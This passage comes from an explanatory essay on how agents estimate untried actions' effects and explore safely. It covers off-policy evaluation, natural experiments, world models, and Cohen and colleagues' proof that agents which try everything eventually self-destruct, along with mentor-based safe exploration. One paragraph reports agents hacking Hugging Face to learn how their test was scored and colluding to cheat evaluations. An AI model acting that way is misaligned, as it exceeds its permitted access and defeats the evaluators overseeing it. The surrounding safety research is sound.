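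Actions she has rarely tried cause a different problem, because the estimate then depends on a few heavily weighted records. If she had used B on only 1% of wet days, she would have about five such days in 1,000, each with a weight of 100, so a single success would add 10 percentage points to her estimate. About one time in six, all five would fail, and she would get 45% again. The problem gets worse when each record covers many steps, because the weights of the steps multiply. If a new policy always takes an action that the old one took half the time, a record of 20 such steps has a weight of 2²⁰, or just over a million, and only about one record in a million counts at all.

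Errors from unrecorded causes are the hardest to detect. Suppose she wrote down the method and the result but not the weather. She used B on half of all days, so each of those days gets a weight of 2, and her estimate is (390 × 2)/1,000, or 78%, the same as without weighting. Keeping records for longer wouldn't help, and she couldn't tell from them that the weather was missing. Hospital records have the same gap if doctors choose treatments partly by how frail a patient looks and don't write that down. Weighting is safer when the records come from a computer program that chose its actions using only recorded data.

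### Rejecting a policy before anyone uses it

A weighted estimate can be right on average and still be far off in one set of records. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, therefore calculate a lower bound on how well the new policy would do. One of the older formulas they compare is

estimate − b × √(ln(1/δ) / 2n),

where b is the largest value a weighted result could have and δ is the chance, fixed in advance, that the bound will turn out too high. For the forager's fish, b is 5. With δ = 0.05 and 1,000 days of records, the bound is 0.60 − 0.19 = 0.41. If her present policy preserves half of her fish, she shouldn't switch yet. If she could pool 10,000 days of records from families with the same habits, and the estimate stayed at 60%, the bound would be 0.54 and she could switch.

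Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh turn this into a procedure in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*. The user sets a minimum performance and an acceptable probability of error, and the algorithm returns a policy that falls below the minimum with at most that probability. A policy it rejects may still be good, because there may have been too few records to show it.

In longer tasks, b can be so large that the older formula is useless. Thomas and colleagues tested the formula on a simulated car that has to climb a hill, using 100,000 records of up to 20 steps each and measuring performance from 0 to 1. The largest possible weighted result was about 2.5 billion, although the largest that occurred was about 316. The formula gave a lower bound of −5,831,000, even though performance can't be below zero. Their own method first reduces any weighted result above a cap to the cap. Since this can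 only lower the average, a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the true one. This method gave a lower bound of 0.154, compared with an estimated performance of 0.191. If no result is below zero, the bound also holds when some actions were never tried, because leaving out their results can only lower the estimate.

They also used a simulator built from data on visitors to a large company's website, where a policy chose between two classes of advertisement. The old policy got about 0.0765 clicks for every 20 advertisements and the new one about 0.086. From 2 million records of the old policy, the method gave a lower bound of 0.077 for the new one. This was above the old policy's rate, so they could conclude with 95% confidence, before running the new policy, that it was better.

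Later methods need less data. *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, by Thomas and Brunskill, reports an estimator whose mean squared error is often orders of magnitude lower than that of earlier ones. But a bound of this kind accounts only for sampling error. The forager who forgot to write down the weather could calculate one too, and with enough records it would rise well above 60%.

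### Natural experiments

Unrecorded causes distort estimates of an action's effect less if something unrelated to those causes determined who acted. In a natural experiment, an accident or an administrative rule determines who acts, without a researcher arranging it.

People who seek out a vaccine may be healthier than those who don't, in ways that medical records don't show. In Wales, however, eligibility for a shingles vaccine depended on exact date of birth. People born before 2 September 1933 were never eligible, while those born on or after that date were eligible for at least a year. *A natural experiment on the effect of herpes zoster vaccination on dementia*, published in 2025, compares people born shortly before and after the cutoff. Of those born a week too early, 0.01% received the vaccine, compared with 47.2% of those born a week later. Receiving it lowered the chance of a new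 dementia diagnosis over seven years by an estimated 3.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 7.1), or about a fifth.

The result assumes that people born a week apart are otherwise alike, and that the date affected dementia only through the vaccine. The second assumption would be false if another health programme had used the same date, but evidence from Australia makes this less likely. Australia's free vaccination programme began on 1 November 2016, and people who had turned 80 just before then never became eligible. According to *The effect of shingles vaccination at different stages of the dementia disease course*, the vaccine appears to have prevented or delayed dementia there too. Other programmes could explain both results only if, in each country, one happened to use about the same cutoff as the vaccine programme.

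Both comparisons concern people of about 80, so they are weaker evidence about what the vaccine would do for someone of 50. An agent can also use only the natural experiments that happen to exist, and the forager has no comparable one for the mushroom.

### Scale models

An agent can also build a copy and act on that instead. The teacher and theatrical producer John Reber wanted to dam San Francisco Bay in two places to turn part of it into two freshwater lakes. According to the Northern California Geological Society's *Army Corps of Engineers San Francisco Bay Model*, his plan was the main reason the Corps built a working model of the bay. The Water Education Foundation's *Bay Model* says that the Corps built the 1.5-acre model in 1957 to predict how proposed developments would affect currents, sediment and the mixing of salt and fresh water. Its pumps produce a tide that lasts 14 minutes.

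Engineers can calculate how much faster tides run in a scale model than in the real bay. A long wave in shallow water travels at a speed proportional to the square root of the depth, so in a model 100 times shallower than the bay, waves travel at a tenth of the speed. If the model is also 1,000 times shorter, waves cross it in a hundredth of the time, and a tidal day of nearly 25 hours takes about 15 minutes.

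Friction and the mixing of salt water don't shrink in the same proportions, so engineers adjust a model like this until it reproduces measurements from the real bay. This shows the model works for the bay as it is. To use it for a bay with two dams, they have to assume the same adjustments would still be right.

ABC10, a local broadcaster, reports that Reber's figures were off and that it was good that someone tested his idea. The model probably prevented an expensive mistake, but because the dams were never built, nobody can compare its prediction with their actual effects.

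### Learned world models

A learned world model is a simulator trained on data instead of programmed with the laws of physics. For a robot, it is typically a video generator trained on recordings, which predicts what the cameras will show after a given movement. The robot's policy uses the predicted image to choose its next movement, the model predicts the next image, and the cycle repeats without any real object moving. Programs that operate computers do the same with predicted screens or text. *R-WoM* (2025) explains that this is useful because many of their actions are irreversible or hard to undo.

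Relying on such a model means assuming that it responds to the policy as the real world would, even in situations that are rare in its training data. The forager's weighted records had the same problem with untried actions, but she could look up how often she had dried fish in the rain, whereas a video model will generate a convincing picture even of situations absent from its training data.

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) checked a Google DeepMind video model's predictions against more than 1,600 trials on real two-armed robots. The model ranked eight versions of a robot policy accurately, although the success rates it predicted were too low. It also predicted which changes to a scene would hurt performance most. A new object to handle did the most harm, followed by a new background and then extra toys on the table.

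The researchers also used the model to look for dangerous behaviour. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand with its gripper. When told to close a laptop, it closed it without first moving a pair of scissors out of the way. The real robot behaved in the same unsafe ways when they set up these scenes with real props, so they learned about both dangers before anyone was hurt. However, the simulations lasted only eight seconds, and in some of them objects appeared from nowhere.

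Other models do well at comparing policies. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), one model's predicted success rates for six robot policies had a correlation of 0.983 with the real ones. But the model received each policy's sequence of actions along with the first image, so the policies never had to react to the model's mistakes.

The errors can go in either direction. The Google DeepMind model made tasks look harder than they were, while both models in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made them look easier. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that earlier models tended to show a robot completing a task after it had failed to grasp the object. Further training cut the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, measured against a conventional simulator. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), some models that used fewer computing steps for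 each image also ranked two robot policies in the wrong order.

World models seem to be least reliable near the point where a policy stops working. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) selected 60 pairs of nearly identical scenes in which a policy did much better in one scene than in the other when run in a conventional simulator. They then ran the same policies in seven world models. In one pair, turning a bottle a further 20 degrees cut a policy's success rate in the simulator from 100% to 0%. Four world models predicted that the rate would rise, one predicted no change, and two predicted a fall of only 20 percentage points.

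The models understated the difference between the two scenes in 400 of the 420 comparisons. This is partly due to how Zhang and colleagues chose the scenes, because a fall from 100% to 0% can't be overstated. But that choice doesn't explain why the models so often got the direction wrong. Even the best model for each type of change identified the easier scene only 59% to 76% of the time, while rerunning the conventional simulator identified it at least 95% of the time.

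A model that predicts success rates fairly well can still be wrong about how a policy fails. The best of the seven world models had a correlation of about 0.6 with the simulator on success rates, but only 0.05 on the stage at which policies failed. When arranging blocks by size, one policy failed while grasping the small block in 66% of its runs. In one world model, that figure was 6% and most of the failures happened later, when the robot put a block down, so an engineer who trusted that model would have tried to improve placing instead of grasping.

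Prediction errors matter more when an agent uses the predictions to choose its actions. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, warns that an agent that looks for the best predicted outcome will tend to pick actions that its model is too optimistic about. Suppose ten actions are all worth nothing, and the model independently rates each one either 1 unit too high or 1 unit too low, with equal probability. The model's expected error is zero, but the action it rates highest will seem to be worth 1 unit in all but about one case in a thousand.

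An accurate simulator doesn't help an agent that ignores it or misreads the results. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents an exact copy of the task's environment to use as a simulator in four kinds of task, including moving a robot arm and pushing boxes around a maze. Most of the agents did slightly worse on average when they could use it, with OpenAI's GPT-5 models as the exception. Across these tasks and a set of questions about images, some agents consulted a simulator in fewer than 1% of cases, and agents misused about 15% of the predictions they got. All of the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

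## Why does exploring everything end in damage?

Records and simulators can't show for certain what an untried action would do, so an agent that wants to be sure it is missing nothing has to try such actions itself. It has to keep trying them, because an action that failed before may work later. Cohen and colleagues prove that, under one assumption about its world, an agent that explores this thoroughly will either cause its own destruction or lose the ability to do so. A capable agent that lost that ability would also be unable to do much else.

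### Assuming that every mistake can be undone

Most guarantees in reinforcement learning rest on the ergodic assumption that an agent can always get back to any state, so no mistake is permanent. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) explain in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* that an algorithm can then explore simply by favouring whatever it has rarely tried. One such algorithm, R-MAX, gives every action it has little data on a bonus equal to the largest reward the environment can give. Researchers call this strategy optimism because it treats the unknown as the best possible outcome. Plaut (2025) points out in *Learning When Not to Learn* that optimism assumes later gains can make up for early mistakes.

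Most physical systems would break before an algorithm had explored them properly. Moldovan and Abbeel's example is a radio-controlled helicopter, which can't recover on its own after a crash. A novice pilot starts by lifting it barely off the ground and setting it down again, and for a long time she stays low enough to land safely by switching it off. An algorithm that favours unfamiliar states could try flying upside down just as early as hovering near the ground, since both are unfamiliar.

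*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) lists other forms of the same assumption. Some researchers return the agent to its starting state from time to time. Others build the assumption into how they measure regret, which is how far the agent's reward falls short of what the best policy would have received. They compare the two only from the states the agent actually reaches. An agent that has damaged itself beyond repair then has no further regret, because the best policy could do no better from that state.

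Without some extra assumption, no learner can be sure of doing well. Plaut and colleagues illustrate this with a "Heaven or Hell" problem, much like Kosoy's example of two actions, one of which is a trap. An untried action might lead to paradise or to disaster, so the agent could do badly whether it tries the action or not.

Rewards can also be "ergodic" in a second sense, that one agent's average over a very long time equals the average over many agents at a single moment. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 for every time step. The direct route takes 10 steps but crosses a crowded area, and on average one trip in a hundred ends with someone wrecking the robot. A safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route earns more per trip on average, about 89 points compared with 80. But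 a robot that always takes it will make 99 deliveries on average before someone destroys it, for a total of 8,910 points. A robot on the safe route passes that total on its 112th trip and keeps earning.

An agent can also be ruined without taking any single fatal step, even when the average outcome is good. In another of Baumann and colleagues' examples, a player starts with 100 and stakes all her money on each toss of a fair coin, gaining 50% on heads and losing 40% on tails. Her money grows by 5% a toss on average. Yet the four equally likely results of two tosses are 225, 90, 90 and 36, so she is ahead in only one of them, and in the long run almost every player ends up with next to nothing.

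### Doing as well as possible in the end

Cohen and colleagues drop the ergodic assumption. They consider an agent that must learn to do well in every world that a computer program could produce, including programs that use random numbers. The agent must meet the standard of asymptotic optimality, which Lattimore and Hutter (2011) defined in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*.

Let every reward lie between 0 and 1. The value of a policy is the total reward that the agent can expect from its present position if it follows the policy, with later rewards counting for less. As in the example of the two buttons, the total is scaled so that a constant reward of 0.5 is worth 0.5. Write V(t) for the value of the agent's own policy at step t, and V*(t) for the value of the best policy from the same position. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every world in the class and with probability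 1,

V*(t) − V(t) → 0 as t → ∞.

It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the same holds for the average gap,

(1/n) × Σ [V*(t) − V(t)] → 0 as n → ∞,

where the sum runs from t = 1 to n.

A weakly optimal agent may make infinitely many serious mistakes, as long as the fraction of its time they take up shrinks to zero. Suppose an agent knows which arm of a bandit is better, but pulls the worse one at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Its average gap shrinks to zero, so it can still be weakly optimal. It isn't strongly optimal, because the gap opens again at each of those steps.

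Both definitions compare the agent with the best policy from its current situation onward. An agent that walks into a state where every reward is 0 forever therefore counts as optimal from then on, since V* and V are both 0. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge this and think it unavoidable for learners in worlds that aren't ergodic. This standard is much easier to meet than one that compares the agent with the best it could have done from the beginning. Researchers already knew that agents built to meet the harder standard in ergodic worlds fall into traps when a world contains them. Cohen and colleagues show that the easier standard is dangerous too.

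### One more try

The proof needs one assumption about the agent's actual world, the No Heaven Assumption. It says that no course of action has a value that approaches 1, or in symbols that

lim sup V(t) < 1 with probability 1,

so the agent's value eventually stays below some ceiling lower than 1. The world may still give the maximum reward infinitely often, but it can't give almost nothing else forever. The assumption is there because an agent that had found such a heaven could stop exploring.

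From this, Cohen and colleagues derive what they call the Try Everything lemma. If a recognizable kind of situation keeps recurring, then for any policy a program could carry out and any number of steps m, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, follow that policy for m steps from that situation infinitely many times.

Suppose a forager lives forever and her value never rises above 0.7. She often passes a bush of bitter berries. She has eaten 50 of them, and each made her briefly ill.

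1. Suppose she never eats another, although she passes the bush infinitely often.
2. Consider a second world that is exactly like hers until she eats a 51st berry, after which every reward is 1.
3. If a program could produce her own world, a slightly longer program could produce this one, so her guarantee has to hold there too.
4. As long as she doesn't eat the 51st berry, both worlds show her the same things, so she behaves the same way in both.
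5. In the second world, she could get a value of 1 by eating a berry each time she passes the bush, but her own policy is worth at most 0.7. The gap of at least 0.3 keeps recurring, so she isn't strongly asymptotically optimal.

So she can't stop at 50 berries, and the same argument applies to every other number. Cohen and colleagues extend the argument to longer sequences of actions by adding one step at a time.

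The argument doesn't depend on how likely the forager thinks the second world is. She may think it has less than one chance in a trillion of being real, but her guarantee has to hold in each world separately, not on average, so an imagined heaven only has to be possible to keep her eating bitter berries. The hell that Leike and Hutter described, by contrast, could keep AIXI from ever departing from its policy only if AIXI gave that hell a high starting probability.

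### From trying everything to destruction

Most actions do no lasting harm however often an agent repeats them, but some carry a risk each time. If an action has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, the agent has a 99% chance of surviving one try and a 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 98% chance of surviving two. The table shows how quickly the chance of survival falls with more tries.

| Number of tries | Chance of survival at 1% risk per try | Chance of survival at 0.1% risk per try |
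|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 300 | 5% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |
| 3,000 | Less than one in a trillion | 5% |

If each try is ten times safer, the agent can make about ten times as many before its chance of survival falls to the same level. If it never stops trying, that chance still falls toward zero.

The theorem states this for events of any kind. An event is accessible infinitely often if there is a recognizable situation that keeps recurring, and a plan of some fixed length that would bring the event about from there with at least some fixed probability ε. By the lemma, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will carry out that plan infinitely many times. After N separate attempts, the chance that the event has still not happened is at most

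(1 − ε)^N,

which goes to 0 as N grows. So every event either happens, with probability 1, or at some point stops being accessible.

One such event is the agent's own destruction. Cohen and colleagues deliberately leave "destruction" undefined because their proof works for any definition. If destruction becomes inaccessible instead, they call the agent incapacitated. A chess program works just as well without being able to destroy itself. But a person who could no longer do anything that might kill her would have to be kept away from sharp objects, heights and much else, and would lose most of what she could do before.

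"Incapacitated" may be too strong a word for some of these cases. Suppose a forager gets better at climbing trees, so that her first climb has a 1/4 chance of killing her, her second 1/9, her third 1/16 and so on. She has at least a 50% chance of surviving all of them, however many she makes. Her risk eventually falls below any fixed ε, so the theorem would count death by climbing as inaccessible, although she climbs better than ever. But to explore everything, she would also have to try climbing blindfolded, again and again. Her improving skill can save her only if the danger shrinks for every plan she could carry out, which would take a very unusual world.

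For weakly optimal agents, the theorem covers only events that could happen during a lasting share of the agent's time. A weakly optimal agent that came to a cliff edge only at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on could always refuse to step off and still be weakly optimal.

The theorem also applies to harm to others. If one of these agents kept having the chance to burn the biologist's ecosystem, it would eventually burn it. Agents have also done harm in search of information outside theory, though not as a case of this theorem. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report published by the AI evaluation organization METR, describes how OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face over several days in July 2026. According to the report, as quoted in SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*,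 the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how their test was scored.

### Three agents that try everything

Cohen and colleagues apply the result to three idealized agents that other work has shown to be asymptotically optimal. Each starts with some credence in every world a program could produce and updates by Bayes' rule, but they explore differently.

The Thompson sampling agent picks a world at random, according to its current credences, and for a while acts as if it were certain of that world. Then it picks again, for a longer period. Suppose the forager with 20 meals left used this method, but picked again before every meal. Each time, she would have a 20% chance of picking "nourishing" and eating the mushroom. Her chance of never picking it in 20 meals is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%, so she would almost certainly eat the mushroom, and about 30% of such foragers would die. She would do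 this even though, by her own credences, tasting has an expected value of 17.5 units and not tasting has 20, because Thompson sampling doesn't involve comparing the two.

BayesExp explores in bursts, whenever the information it expects to gain is above a threshold. During a burst it does whatever it expects to learn most from, regardless of reward. The forager expects to gain 1.49 bits from eating the mushroom. If her threshold started at 3 bits, she would leave the mushroom alone at first, but BayesExp keeps lowering the threshold, and she would eat the mushroom once the threshold fell below 1.49 bits.

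*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) introduces Inq, which decides at random whether to explore at each step instead of using a threshold. The probability that it explores depends on how much it expects to learn from exploring for various lengths of time. Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal if it discounts future rewards at a constant rate, while the other two agents are only weakly so. Lattimore and Hutter had proved that, under any reasonable way of discounting, no agent with a fixed response to each history can meet the strong standard in every computable world. This result doesn't apply to Inq because it chooses at random when to explore.

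All three agents try everything even in worlds that do contain a heaven. Cohen and colleagues also ran approximate versions of them in a simulated grid of 100 squares, where each square had a one in five chance of holding a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The agents explored until they fell into the traps. These versions planned only six moves ahead, so the experiment illustrates the theorem but can't confirm it.

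### Is the demand too strong?

Critics object that nobody needs an agent that does well in every computable world. In some of those worlds, the laws of physics will change tomorrow. People can be confident that the real laws won't, so they can do very well with much less exploration. Michael Cohen, the paper's first author, answers that people are only fairly sure the laws won't change, and that under more realistic kinds of uncertainty we face the same choice between forgoing some knowledge, perhaps along with some good policies, and destroying ourselves. A society that slowed research in fields where a discovery might be catastrophic would be choosing to forgo knowledge.

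Cohen is right that the choice can arise without any change in the laws of physics, as it does for the forager. But his reply supports a weaker conclusion than the theorem does. An agent with realistic doubts can weigh what it might learn against what it might lose, and stop exploring when the possible loss matters more. The agents in the theorem are certain to come to harm only because they must keep testing everything, however unlikely it is to be useful.

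Cohen and colleagues disagree with their critics less than this exchange suggests, because they treat the result as a reason not to ask for asymptotic optimality at all. One of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and didn't try, though it bothered him that he could never settle the question and might be missing a great deal. AIXI can stop exploring in the same way, like the Bayesian agent with two buttons, so it isn't asymptotically optimal. Cohen and colleagues think that stopping is reasonable, given the damage that comes to agents that keep exploring.

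Lattimore and Hutter also describe a computable world that predicts the agent's next action and rewards only a different one. An agent that follows a fixed, computable rule would get 0 there at every step, although a reward of 1 was always available. So a program that makes no random choices can't meet even the weak standard, and the theorem doesn't strictly apply to it. Their proof doesn't rule out programs that make some choices at random, so the theorem could apply to those.

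An agent with a narrower range of hypotheses may face much less danger. Suppose a forager who expects to live indefinitely is certain that the mushroom is nourishing, useless or deadly. To be sure of doing as well as possible in the end, she still has to taste it, because if it is nourishing and she never tries it, she misses out forever. But one taste would show her which it is, so her total risk of dying from it is the 30% credence she gives to its being deadly. The proof of the theorem requires a world where the next taste brings lasting reward although the earlier ones didn't, and she has ruled out all such worlds. She may be wrong to rule them out, or to trust her three credences, and the theorem doesn't help her decide whether she is.

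The theorem also doesn't specify when the damage will happen, so we can infer little from it about agents with finite lives. Suppose an agent explores less and less often, taking a 1% risk of destruction only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. In its first million steps it takes the risk 20 times, and has an 82% chance of surviving. It wouldn't take the risk for the 300th time until step 2²⁹⁹, a number with 91 digits. An agent that took the same risk once every thousand steps would take it for the 300th time by step 300,000.

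A related result does concern agents with a fixed number of rounds. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) define the payoff in each round as the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether is the product of its payoffs. The agent can ask for help from a mentor, another agent it trusts to avoid disaster. They prove that, in general, any learning algorithm either asks for help constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. The exception is when the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn if no mistake were fatal.

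## How can an agent explore without irreversible harm?

An agent can skip some experiments and still learn from many others, but it has to choose which to skip, usually without knowing which are dangerous. Researchers have proposed several procedures for making this choice. Each relies on something the agent is more likely to have than a list of dangers, such as a way to return to an earlier state, a limit on how fast its situation can get worse, or a mentor who already avoids disaster.

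### Going only where return is likely

Moldovan and Abbeel base a rule for exploration on the way novice helicopter pilots stay low enough to land safely. They call a policy safe at level δ if an agent following it, when recalled at a random moment, could return to its starting state with probability at least δ. The agent follows whichever policy explores most among those that are safe at this level.

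The same way back must work in every world the agent thinks possible. Suppose the forager could climb down into a ravine with two exits. One leads home and the other ends in a fall, and she doesn't know which is which. A safe way out exists, but she has only a one-half chance of taking it. The rule also has to apply to whole policies rather than individual places, because an old rope bridge may hold for two crossings but not for ten.

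Deciding whether any policy passes this test is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel replace it with a stricter test that a computer can run quickly. It adds a penalty wherever the agent is unsure what a move will do. In one of their examples, a move has a one in five chance of leaving no way back, and the stricter test counts that chance as two in five. The agent avoids some moves the original test would allow, but any policy that passes the stricter test also passes the original.

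In a test of the method, a simulated rover explored a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars for 15,000 steps. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater that it couldn't leave.

| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty about the terrain |
|---|---|
| None | 3,214 |
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |

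The rover with no safety requirement learned the least, because it soon got stuck in a crater. Among the other rovers, those that accepted more risk learned more. No policy could guarantee that a rover would return.

An agent can also come to harm when its map shows a way back. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) compares several rovers on a smaller patch of Mars. One checked only whether it could return, and its model treated every place as reachable. Another checked only whether its steps were safe, and quickly reached a spot with no safe path to its next target. A rover that checked both explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach.

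The return rule also depends on what counts as the starting state. If the state includes only the biologist's position, she could burn the ecosystem, walk back to her tent, and count as having returned. But if it includes every blade of grass, she can't return even after a short walk, because she has trampled some of the grass. Someone has to decide which changes matter before the agent can apply the rule.

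### Widening a safe set step by step

In some problems the agent only picks a setting, sees the result and picks again, without moving from one state to another. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, present an algorithm for this case called SafeOpt. It needs a threshold h that no result may fall below, at least one setting already known to be safe, and a limit L on how much the result can change per unit of distance between settings.

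After each test, SafeOpt calculates a range that very probably contains the true result at each setting. It then adds an untried setting x′ to the safe set if some safe setting x satisfies

(lower end of the range at x) − L × (distance from x to x′) ≥ h.

Next it looks for safe settings that might be the best and those that might let it widen the set. Of these, it tests the one with the widest range.

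Suppose a physiotherapist is adjusting a nerve stimulator with settings from 1 to 10, and the patient's response must never score below 2. She knows that setting 2 is safe and that the score changes by at most 1 between neighbouring settings. For simplicity, she uses only that limit to work out the range of possible scores for each untried setting. SafeOpt uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which similar settings tend to have similar results.

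| Setting tested | Range for its score | Settings she can now call safe |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.0 to 4.6 | 1 to 4 |
| 4 | 5.0 to 5.6 | 1 to 7 |
| 7 | 2.8 to 3.4 | 1 to 7 |

After the first test, the score at setting 4 could be as low as 4.0 − 2 = 2, which is just acceptable, or as high as 6.6. Setting 4 has the widest range, so she tests it next. By the same reasoning she then jumps to setting 7, where she has to stop. Setting 8 would be safe if the score at 7 were 3.4, but not if it were 2.8, because the score at 8 might then be 1.8. She can test setting 7 again to narrow the range. If it shrinks to between 2.8 and 2.9, even a score of 2.9 is too low to guarantee that setting 8 is safe, and she will never go further, though setting 8 may be harmless and setting 10 may be the best.

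Sui and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SafeOpt never picks an unsafe setting and eventually comes close to the best result it could safely reach. The proof depends on L. If the score could really fall by 2 from one setting to the next, setting 7 might have scored −1 when the physiotherapist tried it. In practice, users can drop L and rely on the statistical model alone. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026), which builds on a later version of SafeOpt, counts a point as safe if its own lower bound is above the threshold. The smoothness assumption is then inside the model, where it is harder to check.

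In tests on film ratings and on records of spinal stimulation in rats, SafeOpt very rarely chose something below the threshold, while a standard algorithm did so early on. In one example, both algorithms started from *Return of the Jedi*, which the viewer had given full marks. The standard algorithm's fourth recommendation was *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, which the viewer rated below the threshold, while SafeOpt's first four films all scored above it.

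The method can't help the forager decide whether to eat her mushroom. A deadly mushroom may look almost the same as a nourishing one, so the safety of one is little evidence that a similar-looking one is safe. She could use the method to find out how much of a mildly irritating plant she can eat.

### Assuming the worst that is plausible

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that ranks its models of the world from most to least probable. The agent takes models from the top of the list until their total probability exceeds a fixed number β, then chooses the policy whose worst result across these models is best. This method doesn't assume that the world is smooth or that the agent can retrace its steps.

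Suppose new evidence makes the forager 90% sure that the mushroom is nourishing, 7% that it is deadly and 3% that it is useless. If β is 0.8, she considers only the "nourishing" model, and she eats the mushroom. If β is 0.95, she must also consider the "deadly" model, under which tasting is worth nothing, so she keeps to the familiar food even though tasting has a higher expected value (36.6 units versus 20).

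If "deadly" had a probability of 4% and "nourishing" 96%, even the forager with a β of 0.95 would ignore the danger. But if β is too high, the agent may do almost nothing. Cohen and Hutter cite an earlier finding that extreme pessimism did more harm than good in practice.

Since a pessimist has little reason to try anything new, Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor. At each step the agent samples one model of the world and one model of the mentor, according to its credences. If the value the mentor would get in that world exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. Suppose the forager draws "nourishing" and a mentor who eats the mushroom. On a scale where 40 units count as 1, the mentor would get 1, while her own cautious plan is worth 0.5. With these draws, if the margin is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, she asks for help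 a quarter of the time.

They prove that this agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that its chance of asking falls to zero. They also prove that, for any event in a chosen class, designers can set β high enough that the agent will very probably never cause the event before the mentor does. The designers don't need to list possible disasters, because the agent is reluctant to cause any event in the class that has no precedent.

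That reluctance applies equally to good events with no precedent. It also doesn't protect against a disaster that has already happened once, for example because the mentor made a mistake. The agent is an idealization, since in general nobody could compute its credences.

### How Mentee decides when to ask

Cohen and colleagues prove that agents which try everything will come to harm. In the same paper, they present an agent called Mentee, which lets a mentor choose its actions when it explores. The rest of the time, it takes the action with the highest expected reward given its current beliefs. The mentor could be a person or an older program and doesn't have to be good at the task, but the designers must trust it not to cause the kind of disaster they fear. For example, they would want a pilot as the mentor for flying and a surgeon for surgery.

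Mentee starts with credences about what the world is like and about how the mentor behaves. It revises the first after every step and the second only when the mentor has acted. To decide whether to ask, it estimates how much it would learn if the mentor took over for a while. Let V(m, k) be the information, in bits, that it expected k steps ago to gain from m steps in a row under the mentor. Its chance of asking is

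Σ 1/(m²(m + 1)) × min{1, (η/m) × V(m, k)},

where the sum runs over every length m = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and for each length over k from 0 to m − 1. The constant η sets how readily it asks.

The weights keep the total from exceeding 1. Each length m has m values of k, so its total weight is 1/(m(m + 1)). This is 1/2 for one step, 1/6 for two, 1/12 for three and so on, and these add up to 1. Mentee includes its recent estimates because some lessons take several steps. If it asked only when the next step looked informative, it might hand over control for one step and take it back halfway through the lesson.

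Suppose η is 0.1 and Mentee has for some time expected to gain 2 bits from the mentor, no matter how long the mentor acts. The formula then gives a 13% chance of asking at each step. When only 0.1 bits are left to learn, the chance falls to about 0.6%.

### What Mentee is guaranteed to do

Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, Mentee's chance of asking its mentor falls to zero and the value of its policy eventually matches or exceeds the value of the mentor's. An agent could easily get the first result alone by never asking, or the second alone by always asking.

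1. Mentee's starting credences leave it a finite amount to learn.
2. If its chance of asking kept rising above some fixed level, the mentor would complete infinitely many informative runs, and Mentee would learn an infinite amount. So the chance must fall to zero.
3. Once the mentor has nothing more to teach, Mentee can predict accurately what would happen if the mentor took over. It can also predict the results of its own policy, because it sees them all the time.
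4. If it kept earning less than the mentor would, it could see this from its own predictions and would switch to the mentor's way of acting.

The proof assumes that the possibilities Mentee considers include the real world and the real mentor, and that Mentee doesn't give the distant future more and more weight over time.

The guarantee compares Mentee with what the mentor could achieve from the same position. It still holds if Mentee falls into a trap, because the mentor could do no better from inside it. Asymptotic optimality, the standard that leads other agents to destruction, has the same weakness.

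The other gap is that Mentee can fall into a trap when the mentor isn't in control. Cohen and colleagues say that only its exploration is safe. Suppose the forager works like Mentee, and her credences are now 0.2 that the mushroom is nourishing, 0.7 that it is useless and 0.1 that it is deadly. Tasting it has an expected value of 21.3 units, more than 20, so she will taste it. She will do so even if her mentor, an old villager, has walked past these mushrooms every day of his life, because Mentee keeps its beliefs about the mentor separate from its beliefs about the world. It learns about the world from what happens after the mentor acts, but not from what he avoids.

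### Mentee among the traps

Cohen and colleagues compared Mentee with the three agents that try everything, on the same simulated grid of traps. Some squares, all at least five moves from the start, held dispensers that gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random.

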